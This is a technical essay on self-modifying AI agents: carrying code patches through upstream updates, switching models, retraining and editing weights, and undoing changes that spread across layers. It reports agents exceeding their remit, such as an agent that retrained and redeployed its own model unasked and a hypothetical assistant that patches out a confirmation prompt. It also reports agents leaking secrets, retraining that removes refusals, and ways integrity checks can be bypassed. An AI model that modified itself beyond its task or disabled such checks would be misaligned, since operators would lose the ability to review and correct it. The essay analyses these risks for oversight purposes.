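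3. *Combining.* The default is a merge. The user can instead choose a rebase, which replays the local commits on top of the new upstream version, or a cherry-pick, which copies only the commits the user lists. The coding agent resolves any conflicts in the staging copy.
4. *Build and tests.* The controller refreshes the installed add-ons for chat channels and model providers, builds the program and runs the tests. A failure stops the update.
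5. *Confirmation.* The coding agent shows the user the changed files, the required migrations and the rollback command, and asks once for permission to go ahead.
6. *Snapshot.* The controller stops the assistant and copies the data that changes during use, including its databases and stored credentials. If the assistant was in the middle of a reply, the reply is lost.
7. *Switch-over.* The controller moves the live copy to the tested commit and rebuilds it. The assistant stays off until every required migration has succeeded.
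8. *Health checks.* The controller restarts the assistant. For up to 60 seconds it checks that the service is running, that its command connection exists and that a simple command succeeds.
9. *Rollback.* If the restart or a health check fails, the controller restores the old code and the snapshot, then restarts the old version.

The snapshot is necessary because the tag covers only code. The new version may have converted the databases to a new layout, and the old code might not be able to read them.

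The three health checks are fairly basic, and an assistant that books every meeting an hour late would pass them all. NanoClaw's documentation advises users to send a test message on every channel after an update, which would reveal a dead connection but probably not a scheduling error like this one.

### The startup check

After a successful update, the controller records the program's version number, commit and tree hash (a fingerprint of the files in that commit). Each time NanoClaw starts, it compares these three values with the running code and stops if any differ. An earlier edition of the documentation, NanoClaw's *Upgrading*, describes checking only the version number.

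An agent that commits the time-zone patch to its own code doesn't need to change the version number, so the older check would have let the altered program start. The patch does change the commit and the tree hash, so the newer check stops the program from starting. A user who wants to keep the patch has to follow a documented procedure to record it.

The check establishes that somebody recorded the change, which is little evidence of its quality. If Git can't identify the running copy, perhaps because someone exported the files without their history, NanoClaw prints a warning and compares only the version number. A user can also write the record by hand, which the documentation calls a last resort, and any program with the user's access could presumably do the same. The check therefore protects better against accidents, such as downloading and merging an update with plain Git commands, than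 against an attacker.

### Three ways to carry changes forward

An operator can merge the code itself, record each change in writing and reapply it, or keep the changes outside the original files.

| Method | What carries the time-zone repair forward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Merge or rebase | The edited line | A clean merge can still break behaviour |
| Replay | A written entry with the purpose, the file and the instructions | Anything missing from the record disappears |
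| Add-on | A separate file that converts the time before booking | The original program needs a suitable place to attach it |

Cohere uses rebases because they keep its own commits together and visible on top of upstream's. An agent first confirms that the tests pass on the old version, so it can recognise new failures. It then rebases, runs the tests, makes repairs and repeats until the tests pass or it has to ask a person. Cohere reports that this has cut the time for an update from weeks to days, though it gives no figures for individual releases. It also warns that the agent has little guidance when test coverage is thin.

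*Semantic vendoring* introduces Regraft, a tool that applies three-way merging to code copied from another project. Git can't find a common ancestor for such code because the two projects have separate histories, so Regraft saves an untouched copy of the upstream code as a commit in the user's project. If someone later drops that commit or squashes it into another, the ancestor is gone, and no tool can reliably separate local edits from upstream's. Users can also attach notes on why they made an edit, and the agent receives these when it resolves a conflict. Such notes would be useful for self-modifying agents, since the session in which the agent decided on a patch may be long over. The post describes the design but reports no trials of it.

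NanoClaw offers a replay tool for heavily modified forks. A coding agent compares the fork with upstream, asks the user about unclear changes and writes a guide to the fork's changes. It then follows the guide to reapply them to a clean copy of upstream. In an example from Tessl's *migrate-nanoclaw*, a simple entry gives the purpose (the assistant should answer to "@Bob" instead of "@Andy"), the file and the value to change. An entry for translating outgoing messages into Spanish also includes the code, because a new session would otherwise have no record of which translation service the user had chosen.

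Replaying avoids textual conflicts because there is nothing to merge, but semantic conflicts can remain. An agent that reapplies the Lisbon patch to the new upstream code will still book the meeting an hour late. The stated purpose helps because an agent that reads "Book meetings in the user's time zone" might notice that upstream now does this and that the patch is no longer needed. The guide is also easier for a reviewer to read than hundreds of diffs.

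The drawback is that the guide has to be complete. The tool warns the user about commits made after the guide was written, but those changes are lost if the user proceeds anyway. Its rollback is also weaker than the ordinary update's. It resets the code to a tag but takes no snapshot of the data, on the grounds that a migration touches only code. But the new version may convert the databases once it runs, a situation NanoClaw's update documentation warns about.

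The third method aims to make both merging and replaying easy. NanoClaw's customisation guide tells users to turn every change into a skill, which here means an add-on with its own code and installation instructions. A good skill adds new files and perhaps a line to an existing file, and has a test for each place where it touches the rest of the program. If an update moves something the skill needs, a test should fail and show where. Changes made directly to the core lack this protection.

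Add-ons work well for a new chat channel, but less well for changing what the program already does, because the developers may not have provided an extension point where the user needs one. David Crawshaw makes this argument in exe.dev's *Devtools must be open source*. He had the coding agent Shelley build a tool into itself that condenses each diff as soon as Shelley commits it, which he thinks would have been miserable to do through another editor's extension system. He argues that with capable agents, the source code can replace the extension system.

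Crawshaw proposes handling updates with a prompt that runs every night. An agent fetches upstream's changes, rebases the local ones on top and must then "check that the software works as intended and replace the current version". Shelley has this built in, so it maintains its own modifications, unlike NanoClaw's assistant. The prompt has no confirmation step and doesn't mention a snapshot or a rollback. Crawshaw accepts that for single-user software, "does it seem to work?" can often replace careful review. This is reasonable for a high-contrast display, because the user will notice the next morning if it is missing. It is much less reasonable for a spending limit, because a missing limit looks the same as a working one until the agent overspends.

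Crawshaw writes that the ongoing burden of personalising software has disappeared. *Changing Devtools Is Cheap* replies that the burden is now on people's attention, since somebody still has to make decisions like the one about focus mode at unpredictable times. Cohere's account partly supports both sides. Its agent did most of the work, but when the company updated a different fork, a person had to deal with some of the problems.

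### How well models resolve conflicts

All these methods rely on a model to resolve conflicting changes. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) collected 7,938 merge conflicts from 1,439 public projects in 11 programming languages and compared models' resolutions with the code developers committed. The best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the developers' code in 52.6% of conflicts across all languages and 62.5% of those in Java.

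A wrong answer may be worse than none, because an unresolved conflict is visible and a bad resolution isn't. If c is the share of correct resolutions, w the share of wrong ones and k the harm of a wrong one relative to the benefit of a correct one, the net benefit is

c − k × w

The table applies this to three of the Java results with k = 2, counting every answer that differs from the developers' as wrong.

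| Model | Same as the developers | Different | Left unresolved | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 34.1% | 3.4% | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.2% | 27.6% | 21.2% | −4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 39.7% | 17.9% | 42.4% | +3.9 |

Schesch and Ernst write that every model would do net harm at this ratio, but their Java figures show a slight net benefit for Grok 4. Of the three models, Grok 4 matched the developers least often and left the most conflicts for a person to resolve. An operator might therefore prefer an agent that stops when it is unsure, even if it completes fewer updates alone.

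These figures probably overstate the harm, because a different answer can also be correct. The models date from 2025 and were given only a short excerpt around each conflict, whereas an agent updating a fork can read the whole project and run its tests. But the benchmark left out long conflicts, which may be harder.

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) tested newer models on 49 Java conflicts in which the two sides were truly incompatible. The models could retry up to four times if their code failed basic checks. GPT-5.4 matched the developers' solution in 55% of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash matched it in 62% of those it answered. The best conventional merge tool matched it in only 37%, mainly because it left more conflicts unresolved.

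Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the answers matched. On 292 earlier examples that people had labelled, it never accepted a bad resolution but rejected about a third of the good ones, so Shen treats the results as lower bounds. However, the judge accepted four of the five answers that failed the basic checks, such as code that wasn't valid Java. The labelled examples came from conventional tools, and the judge evidently does accept some bad resolutions written by models. A few wrong acceptances wouldn't change the overall findings, but they are a good reason to build the program before a person or model reviews the merge.

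Even a fairly reliable model can make mistakes in a large update. If it resolves each conflict correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of resolving 20 conflicts correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%. No study cited here measures complete updates of self-modified agents, so their success rate is unknown.

### Security fixes and version numbers

A fork receives an upstream security fix only when someone applies it there. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) traced known flaws from 7,162 projects through a public archive of source code. It found 2.2 million forks with possibly vulnerable commits of their own, and about 1.7 million of these still seemed to lack a fix in their latest version.

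Most of those forks probably have no real users, so the researchers selected popular, recently active ones with serious flaws. They checked 195 combinations of fork and flaw by hand and found that the fix was missing in 135. One fork accounted for 100 of the 195. A missing fix also doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Maintainers responded about 13 cases and confirmed nine. The maintainers of Sony's Linux fork repaired theirs within days, but most of the others who replied said they lacked the resources. An agent could do some of that work, provided it learns of the flaw.

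An agent running a modified fork may not learn of a known vulnerability in its code, because the usual databases identify vulnerable code by version number or commit, and they cover only the original project's commits. Once the agent has committed its own patch, the fork's latest commit has an identifier that appears in no database. Searching for that identifier returns no known vulnerabilities, even if the code has several.

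Version numbers can also be misleading. The fork that protoLabsAI describes was at version 0.26 while upstream was at 0.15. If an advisory listed a flaw as fixed in upstream's 0.16, a simple scanner would treat the fork as safe even if it lacked the fix. Conversely, if a maintainer copies only the fix and leaves the version number alone, the scanner would still flag the fork as vulnerable. Lefeuvre and colleagues had this second problem with commits, because a copied fix gets a new identifier. Adding a method to recognise such copies raised the share of correct alarms from 41% to 69%.

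yoyo-evolve has a related problem. Its developer invites people to fork the agent and let each copy evolve by itself, but according to yoyo-evolve's *Grow Your Own Agent*, the built-in update command looks for releases of the original project, not of the fork. A user who relied on it could end up with a program that lacks everything their own copy had changed. Maintainers of forks are supposed to rebuild from source instead.

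A simple remedy is to record the last upstream commit that the fork fully includes, along with any fixes copied separately. When an advisory appears, the operator or the agent can check whether the fork has the fix instead of relying on the version number.

### Lost safeguards and a compromised upstream

An update can remove a protection that the operator added. When NanoClaw refreshes its channel add-ons, it overwrites any manual edits. Suppose an operator has changed the Telegram add-on to ignore messages from strangers. After the refresh, the assistant answers everyone, and the tests still pass unless the operator wrote a test for this rule. NanoClaw advises users to commit their edits before refreshing, which keeps a copy of the rule but doesn't reapply it.

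A merge can also preserve a weakness that upstream has removed. Suppose an agent added an entry to its fork's list of forbidden settings before upstream replaced that list with a list of permitted settings, as OpenClaw did after its two advisories. The two changes would conflict. The coding agent that updates NanoClaw is instructed to preserve intentional local customisations, and an agent following a similar rule might keep the forbidden list and the weakness that came with it.

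Comparing the fork with upstream before and after the update would reveal both errors. NanoClaw's coding agent is supposed to report the remaining differences at the end, but by then the new version is already running. Making the comparison before the confirmation would be safer, as would keeping tests for important safeguards where neither the merge nor the agent can alter them.

Updating quickly has its own risk, because an attacker might take over the upstream project. NanoClaw's update procedure first downloads and runs the newest controller from upstream's main branch, even if the user has chosen to receive only stable releases. This gives an old copy the latest safety checks, but a malicious controller would run on the user's computer before the user had seen any of the changes. The migration tool likewise replaces its own instructions with upstream's latest and follows them. An automatic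 scan by the security company Snyk, displayed on Tessl's site, rates the migration tool critical but passes the update tool, although both run material fresh from upstream.

The staging copy keeps faulty code away from the live assistant, but it offers little protection against malicious code, because building and testing the code means running it. An operator could build and test it in a sandbox without passwords or access keys. The operator could also install security fixes at once but wait a few days before installing ordinary releases, which would give other people time to notice an attack. Crawshaw's nightly prompt includes neither precaution, so it could install a malicious commit within a day.

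### Which version did anyone assess?

After enough local changes, a shared name no longer identifies a particular program. *Changing Devtools Is Cheap* describes a large technology company where several teams modified their own copies of Perfetto, a tool for analysing software performance. An engineer there is now trying to bring the copies back together, because each team means something different by "Perfetto". People made those changes, but self-modifying agents such as Hope and yoyo-evolve's forks can drift apart without human edits.

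A security audit or safety test of the original release therefore applies to a fork only as far as the tested parts are unchanged. The operator needs to know which parts those are, partly because changing a system can alter the legal duties attached to it. If an assessor writes down the tree hash from NanoClaw's startup record, anyone can later check whether a copy has the same code, whatever its name or version number. Two assistants with the same hash can still behave differently, because the hash doesn't cover their memories, their settings or the model they call.

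## Replacing or retraining the underlying model

Two agents with identical code, memories and permissions can behave very differently if they run on different models. A better harness can't supply an ability that the model lacks, so an agent also has a practical reason to change its model. The agent can switch to another model, train its current one further, or edit the weights directly.

| Change | What the agent needs | What a reviewer sees | What it affects |
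|---|---|---|---|
| Select another model | Write access to one setting, and an account with the provider | One changed name | Every call that uses the setting |
| Train the model further | The weights, training data, suitable hardware and a way to deploy the result | The data, a training script and a new file of numbers | Every program that loads the new weights |
| Edit the weights directly | The weights, a way to run code on them and a way to deploy the result | A program, often short, and a new file of numbers | Every program that loads the new weights |

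### Choosing another model

Suppose the calendar assistant has instructions to keep its costs down, so it changes the model named in its settings file to a cheaper one. The edit changes a single word and leaves the memory, skills and permissions as they were, but a different model now interprets all of them.

Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent able to choose its own models could find a more capable or less constrained one through ordinary settings changes. Switching models can make the agent better at working alone, change what it refuses to do, give malicious instructions more ways to reach it, and alter its costs by orders of magnitude. Users may not notice the switch, because they send requests the same way as before. Ouroboros therefore treats the choice of model as a configuration change to audit, and records the model settings in force for each reviewed edit.

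The paper presents this as a risk but doesn't measure it. A test by the research company AE Studio, described in TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, illustrates how refusals and cost can change together. Coding agents had to repair a pricing service while guarding a secret token, and other agents on a forum offered the solution in exchange for the token. GPT-6.1 Sol refused in all 50 of its trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was among the models that leaked the most secrets.

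At the listed prices, a job with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens costs $30 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $4.20 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. An assistant that switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash on price alone would save 86% but could become much easier to persuade to reveal a password. The test covered too few models to establish that cheaper ones are generally less safe.

Changing a setting can greatly alter an agent's ability without replacing the model. The coding model Laguna S 2.1 has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. According to The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model*, switching this mode off lowers the model's score on one coding benchmark from 40.4% to 16.5%, and on Terminal-Bench from 70.2% to 60.4%. An agent that turned off thinking to save money would lose more than half its score on the first benchmark and about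 a seventh on the second.

A new model can also behave in ways the operator didn't expect. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that a Qwen model tried to send a piece of test text to a server in Beijing during a security test by Cohere, a potential competitor of Alibaba. Outside researchers thought the behaviour was probably left over from training and not a deliberate attempt to take data. The sandbox stopped the transfer, so an operator who changes models shouldn't loosen the sandbox at the same time.

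An agent's choice of model may also break a rule unrelated to the model's ability. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. An AI agent at one of those agencies could violate the order by changing the model name in its configuration file to a DeepSeek model.

Even the short list of permitted settings that OpenClaw introduced after its two security advisories still let the agent change a few model settings. A safer arrangement would let the agent choose only among models that the operator has already tested in the same harness, with the same tools and permissions.

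### Training on self-written material

Training stores a lesson in the model's weights, so the agent no longer has to load it into its context. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. Given a new passage, the model produces a "self-edit", which may restate the information in several ways and specify how the training should run. Ordinary fine-tuning on this material then updates the weights.

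MIT News compares the training material to a student's study sheets. The model can choose what to study, how fast to learn and how many rounds of training to run. The aim is for it to learn which material produces a better model after training.

Training on varied restatements of a fact matters because a model can learn to recite a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts and tested them with different kinds of questions. Varied restatements reduced the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 percentage points to 5.4. The paper tracked the facts through 20 to 100 later updates and left open whether a model can keep accumulating knowledge this way. For the calendar assistant, a note saying "The user is in Lisbon" takes far less compute than training and is much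 easier to correct when she moves.

### An agent that retrained its own successor

SEAL's designers set out to have a model change its weights. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), by the security research company Irregular, describes a coding agent that did so during a routine repair. One instance of an open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download and run, powered the agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both instances loaded the same file of weights, which Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, identifies as a Qwen model.

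The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, a request to subtract 1.09 from every rating and put the results in a new column should have produced:

```
kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)
```

Before the agent began work, the application failed every test query that Irregular had set aside. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to all three, along with the application's code and tools for evaluating it.

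The agent concluded that the model it shared with the application was the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. This changed the application and every later instance of the coding agent, so the repair was a self-modification whether or not the agent considered that effect. The instance that did the work presumably finished its session on the old weights.

Irregular found that capable models proposed fine-tuning even when neither the task nor the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to training tools and the weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application itself. This pattern looks like ordinary engineering with the available tools and gives no sign that the agents set out to change themselves.

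Training was also a reasonable response to the task, since no model could have learned kelp beforehand and the experiment supplied everything needed to teach it. The study therefore shows that an ordinary instruction can lead to retraining, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in companies, many of which rent a model whose weights their agents can't change. Putting a guide to kelp in the application's prompt would have been a smaller fix and would have left the coding agent unchanged.

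Irregular showed that the retrained model could also memorize sensitive information during training and later reproduce it without access to the source. According to Collins, the researchers planted six invented values, and the model reproduced three of them after retraining. Six values are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but leaking even one real password would be serious. File permissions on a customer log don't protect its contents once they have been memorized by a model that outsiders can query.

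Irregular also found that an agent could remove a learned refusal from the model by retraining it. Both kinds of change affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

An operator may have good reasons to let an agent train models and to let it deploy software. Irregular points out that the two permissions together allow lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. It recommends that operators decide in advance whether the task includes changing the model, and that they require the result to be evaluated and approved. Giving the coding agent its own read-only copy of the weights would also help, because repairs to the application could then not change the agent.

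### Editing the weights directly

A model can also change weights without training, by writing a program that alters selected weights directly. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes a blog post of 2 November 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra did this to a much smaller model and raised its score on a mathematics test about sixfold. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because it had been trained on earlier experiments by people.

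Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights had edited its own weights. The model received those weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. It could write code, inspect its internal states and run itself up to 20 times to compare versions. The researchers blocked the usual training methods, so every change had to come from the code the model wrote.

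Many of the model's answers failed because they never ended. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. The model compared its internal states during finished and unfinished answers and looked for a direction, u, that separated them. It could then weaken that direction in a matrix of weights W:

W ← W − α u uᵀ W

Here α is the fraction of the layer's output along u to remove. If a layer would have produced (3, 4) and u points along the first coordinate, α = 0.05 changes the output to (2.85, 4). Editing one early layer this way raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

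A second protocol added a check before the model submitted an edit. The researchers' program tested the edit once on practice problems that the model couldn't read, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew in five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 held-out problems, each answered eight times. This gain of about 260 correct answers out of 3,920 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Another edit gained 4.0 points. The third gained 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Two earlier sessions had submitted nothing.

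Fan and colleagues correctly write that the model in use only gets better over the eight sessions, but each session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three unrelated gains would come out in rising order one time in six by chance. The result is evidence that a model can find a useful edit to itself, but not that one edit makes the next easier to find.

The gain also seems to come largely from finishing more answers. In one session's initial diagnosis, 80.5% of answers ran out of space, but 96% of the completed ones were correct. A harness that detected repetition and restarted the answer might also recover some of the unfinished answers, but unlike the edit, it would use extra computation each time.

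In a separate task, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to 0%. The undamaged model identified the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, along with those in 19 healthy matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Changing only the faulty matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so the unnecessary edits to healthy matrices lowered accuracy by 22 points.

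Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit. The 4- and 9-billion-weight versions added random noise to their weights and could no longer solve any problems. The 9-billion-weight version submitted its edit even though its own tests had shown no correct answers.

The researchers conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. The repair task supports this, since models of every size worked under the same conditions. The evidence for self-improvement is weaker, because the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded only in sessions with a shorter answer limit, which let it run more tests. Under the limit used for all sizes, it withdrew its edit too.

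By 26 November, The Rio Times had found no independent replication, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. The researchers tested one family of models on mathematics and image problems. They ask for a safety evaluation and human approval before anyone uses a self-edited model, but their tests measure only accuracy and whether the model finishes its answers.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can follow the time "15:00" through a patch to the calendar tool and work out when the meeting will be. A model's weights contain no such readable line, and fine-tuning can change all of them slightly. Reading 27 billion weights at one per second would take more than 850 years, and even then the reviewer could not work out from them what the model will refuse.

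A short edit is easier to read than a long one, but hardly easier to judge. The best edit in the self-rewriting study added 0.5 to one type of value in every layer of a certain kind. A reader could confirm this from the program but could not have predicted that accuracy would rise by 6.6 points. An edit can also affect tasks that were not used to develop it, and harmful effects could spread as widely as helpful ones. In the repair task, the model developed its repair using only text problems, yet the repair raised the damaged copy's accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%.

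Before retraining, the reviewer can at least read the data and the script. They might find a customer's password among the examples, which is much easier to remove before training than after. But they can't tell from the examples everything the model will learn.

Saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, let the operator return to the exact earlier model, though they don't explain a change. At two bytes per weight, a 27-billion-weight model takes up about 54 GB, so keeping several versions is practical. The Rio Times reports the researchers' claim that people can undo the model's edits as they would a commit. This isn't always possible from the edited weights alone. Someone could subtract the added 0.5, but once a program has cut an extreme value down to a limit, the original value can't be recovered without a checkpoint.

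A fingerprint of the checkpoint shows which weights are running. The model card in FriendliAI's *Dynamical SDL1 35B A3B*, for example, gives a fingerprint of the finished weights, the exact version of the original model and the order of the training stages. As with a skill or a fork, the fingerprint shows that something changed but not how the change affects behaviour. Operators who rent a model usually can't fingerprint its weights and have to rely on the provider's version name.

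To learn about behaviour, the operator has to run the old and new models on the same tasks. Fan and colleagues use a paired test that also gives both versions the same random seed, the starting number for the random choices in an answer. For m problems with n answers each, the average change is

δ = (1/m) Σ_i d_i, where d_i = (1/n) Σ_j (g¹_ij − g⁰_ij)

Here g is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The superscript 1 marks the edited model, and the superscript 0 marks the original. If the original gets two of four answers right on a problem and the edited model gets three, d for that problem is 0.25.

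The average can improve even when some answers get worse. In the last test of the model's early-layer edit, 14 answers changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. A reviewer should look at those 4, because they may have something in common. The same method works for refusals if g records whether the model declined a request it should decline.

Rare failures need many trials. Suppose a model passes all n independent trials. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

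(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

GPT-6.1 Sol refused all 50 requests, which puts p, the upper bound on its leak rate, at about 5.8%. The result therefore doesn't rule out a leak in about one of every 18 similar attempts. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and even that would apply only to requests like those tested.

The tests should cover every role the model has. In Irregular's setup, testing only kelp translation could have shown a clear success and missed a change in the coding agent. The operator can also plant invented secrets in the training data, as Irregular did, and check whether the new model reproduces them. The agent must not have access to the final test questions, because it could train the model on the answers. Until the new weights have passed, the coding agent can keep using the old checkpoint, even if the application tries the new one.

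## Undoing changes that have spread between levels

An operator can use a saved checkpoint to restore the exact weights a model had before retraining. Restoring a whole agent is harder because a bad change may have led to changes at other levels by the time anyone notices it.

### How one change leads to others

Suppose the calendar assistant changes a line in its self-description from "Ask when a request is unclear" to "Be decisive and don't bother the user with questions". When the user wants to move lunch with Ana to next week, the assistant picks Tuesday without asking. It then saves the note "Lunch with Ana is on Tuesdays", which records its guess as a fact. After several similar requests, it writes a skill that moves any meeting to the first free slot. Finally, because it always approves the calendar tool's confirmation prompt before sending invitations, it patches the tool to skip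 the prompt.

A month later, the operator finds the new line and restores the old one. The model now has an instruction to ask, but also a note that seems to answer the question and a skill that leaves it out. Even if the model pauses, the patched tool sends the invitations without confirmation.

Researchers have tested some links in such a chain. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as impatience or tolerance for risk in agents' memories, then gave the agents tasks where those preferences didn't apply. The agents still chose worse settings when they called tools. Across eight models, the rate of degraded settings was 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the 105 scenarios to provoke this effect, so the rates show that models are susceptible but not how often the effect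 occurs in ordinary use.

### A score for each layer

*Layered Mutability*, by the researcher Krti Tallam, offers a way to compare the parts of an agent that can change. It has five layers:

- pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities
- post-training alignment, which shapes its default behaviour and what it refuses
- self-narrative, which includes self-description files
- memory
- later changes to the weights, including those the agent makes itself

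A changed self-narrative affects what the agent notices and stores, and the stored material may later become training data. A model with new weights may also interpret an unedited self-narrative differently.

Each layer receives a "governance load", a score for how hard it is to keep under control:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is the mutation rate (how often the layer changes), c is downstream coupling (how strongly it affects later behaviour), r is reversibility, and o is observability. All four range from 0 to 1. The 0.05 prevents division by zero when nobody can observe the layer at all.

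| Layer, from highest load to lowest | g | μ | c | r | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later weight changes | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Memory | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pretraining | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Self-narrative | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

For memory, the calculation is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.61. Tallam chose these values to illustrate the formula and didn't measure them, so the resulting ranking isn't evidence that memory is harder to govern than a self-description.

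The framework has no layer for source code, but we can apply its formula to a patch by assuming values. Suppose an agent seldom edits its code (μ = 0.2), the code strongly affects behaviour (c = 1.0), and the harness logs every edit and can easily revert it (r = 0.9, o = 0.9). The score is 0.2 × 1.0 × 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.02, the same as for the self-narrative. If the patch removes the logging and the rollback function, reversibility might fall to 0.10 and observability to 0.15. The score then rises to 0.2 × 1.0 × 0.9 / 0.20 = 0.90, the same as for changes to the weights.

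A change to source code can therefore alter the formula's terms for other levels as well as its own. If the deleted log also recorded changes to memory, memory's observability might fall from 0.55 to 0.15, and memory's score would triple to 1.82 even though no memory had changed. Reviewers should apply the formula to the agent as it will be after the patch.

The self-narrative's low score depends on its reversibility rating of 0.95. That rating seems right for the file, because anyone with a copy can restore the old text, but it may be too high for the behaviour the file has caused.

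### Restoring the self-description but not the memory

Tallam tested this with an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The original self-description specified careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and an edited version specified concise, decisive answers with few caveats. During a training phase, the agent repeatedly received messages that favoured speed over completeness, and it decided which exchanges to save.

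The agent then gave advice on five tasks, such as whether to approve a contract with a vague clause before the end of the quarter. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Saved during training | 7.0 | 7.0 |
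| Reverted | Original | Saved during training | 5.4 | 3.6 |

After the original self-description returned, (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, or 68%, of the shift towards a decisive style remained.

The shift was reversible, though. Restoring the self-description and clearing the memory would give the model the same inputs as in the control condition, where the score was 2.0. The result shows that the effect persisted through memory.

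It is less clear that the edited self-description put the effect in the saved memories. The training messages asked for speed, and an agent with the original self-description might have saved those requests too and become just as brisk. A fifth condition, with the same training but the original self-description throughout, would have tested this. The experiment does show that saved memories can outweigh a self-description, so an operator who restores only the self-description file may not undo the change. But the experiment used one model family, five tasks and a judge from the same company as the agent's model.

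In April 2026, Tallam ran a pilot with ten tasks and two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Tallam measured how far the answers moved in meaning from the control answers, rather than using a judge. After the self-description was restored, an average of 78% of the distance remained for one model and 80% for the other.

These figures are weak evidence of a lasting effect from the edit. The pilot's memory was a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers, which neither model had written. The reverted agent's context therefore seems to have contained nothing from the edit, and the distance may show only that unrelated text changes a model's answers. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate a memory effect from a general effect of context, and plans a larger study that includes filler text of matching length.

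A longer experiment gives clearer evidence that removing a memory can remove the behaviour it supports. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), 13 agents spent 30 hours in a world that starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers. Nearly all of them learned that throwing a rock hard enough produces more blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's memory files, the agent built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on three other goals didn't change.

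That technique was easy to identify in the files. The calendar assistant's habit of not asking questions would be harder to erase because it may not appear in any single note.

### Removing one change or restoring a snapshot

An operator can try to remove a bad change and everything that came from it, or return the agent to an earlier snapshot. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested removal on an agent that wrote new skills after each of five rounds of command-line tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 48% with 35 skills to 62% with 105 in the third round, then fell to 50% with 179.

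The researchers attribute part of the fall to faulty skills that the agent had in its context when it wrote later ones. For example, a bad skill for resolving Git conflicts led to two more bad skills, for merging and rebasing. Deleting the eight harmful source skills recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since the peak. Deleting both the source skills and the skills that descended from them recovered 6.7 points.

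Because the skills are text, an operator who had a copy of the full set from the third round could put it back and expect roughly the 62% it scored then. Shang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the damage is structurally irreversible and that no later operation can restore the earlier performance. Restoring the copy would mean losing the 74 skills added since, some of them probably useful. The experiment also had only 50 tasks and wide margins of error, so the exact shares recovered are uncertain.

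The preferred remedy is to test each skill before the agent can use it. Under this review gate, the agent reached 72% with 37 skills. Prevention worked better than cleanup in this case, but a gate will miss some faults, so operators still need a way to undo them.

Selective removal keeps good later work, but it requires a record of which changes came from which earlier ones. Skill libraries usually don't record which other skills were in context when the agent wrote a new one. The system in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) stores each skill with its version, its parent version and the task records behind it, which would help with selective removal.

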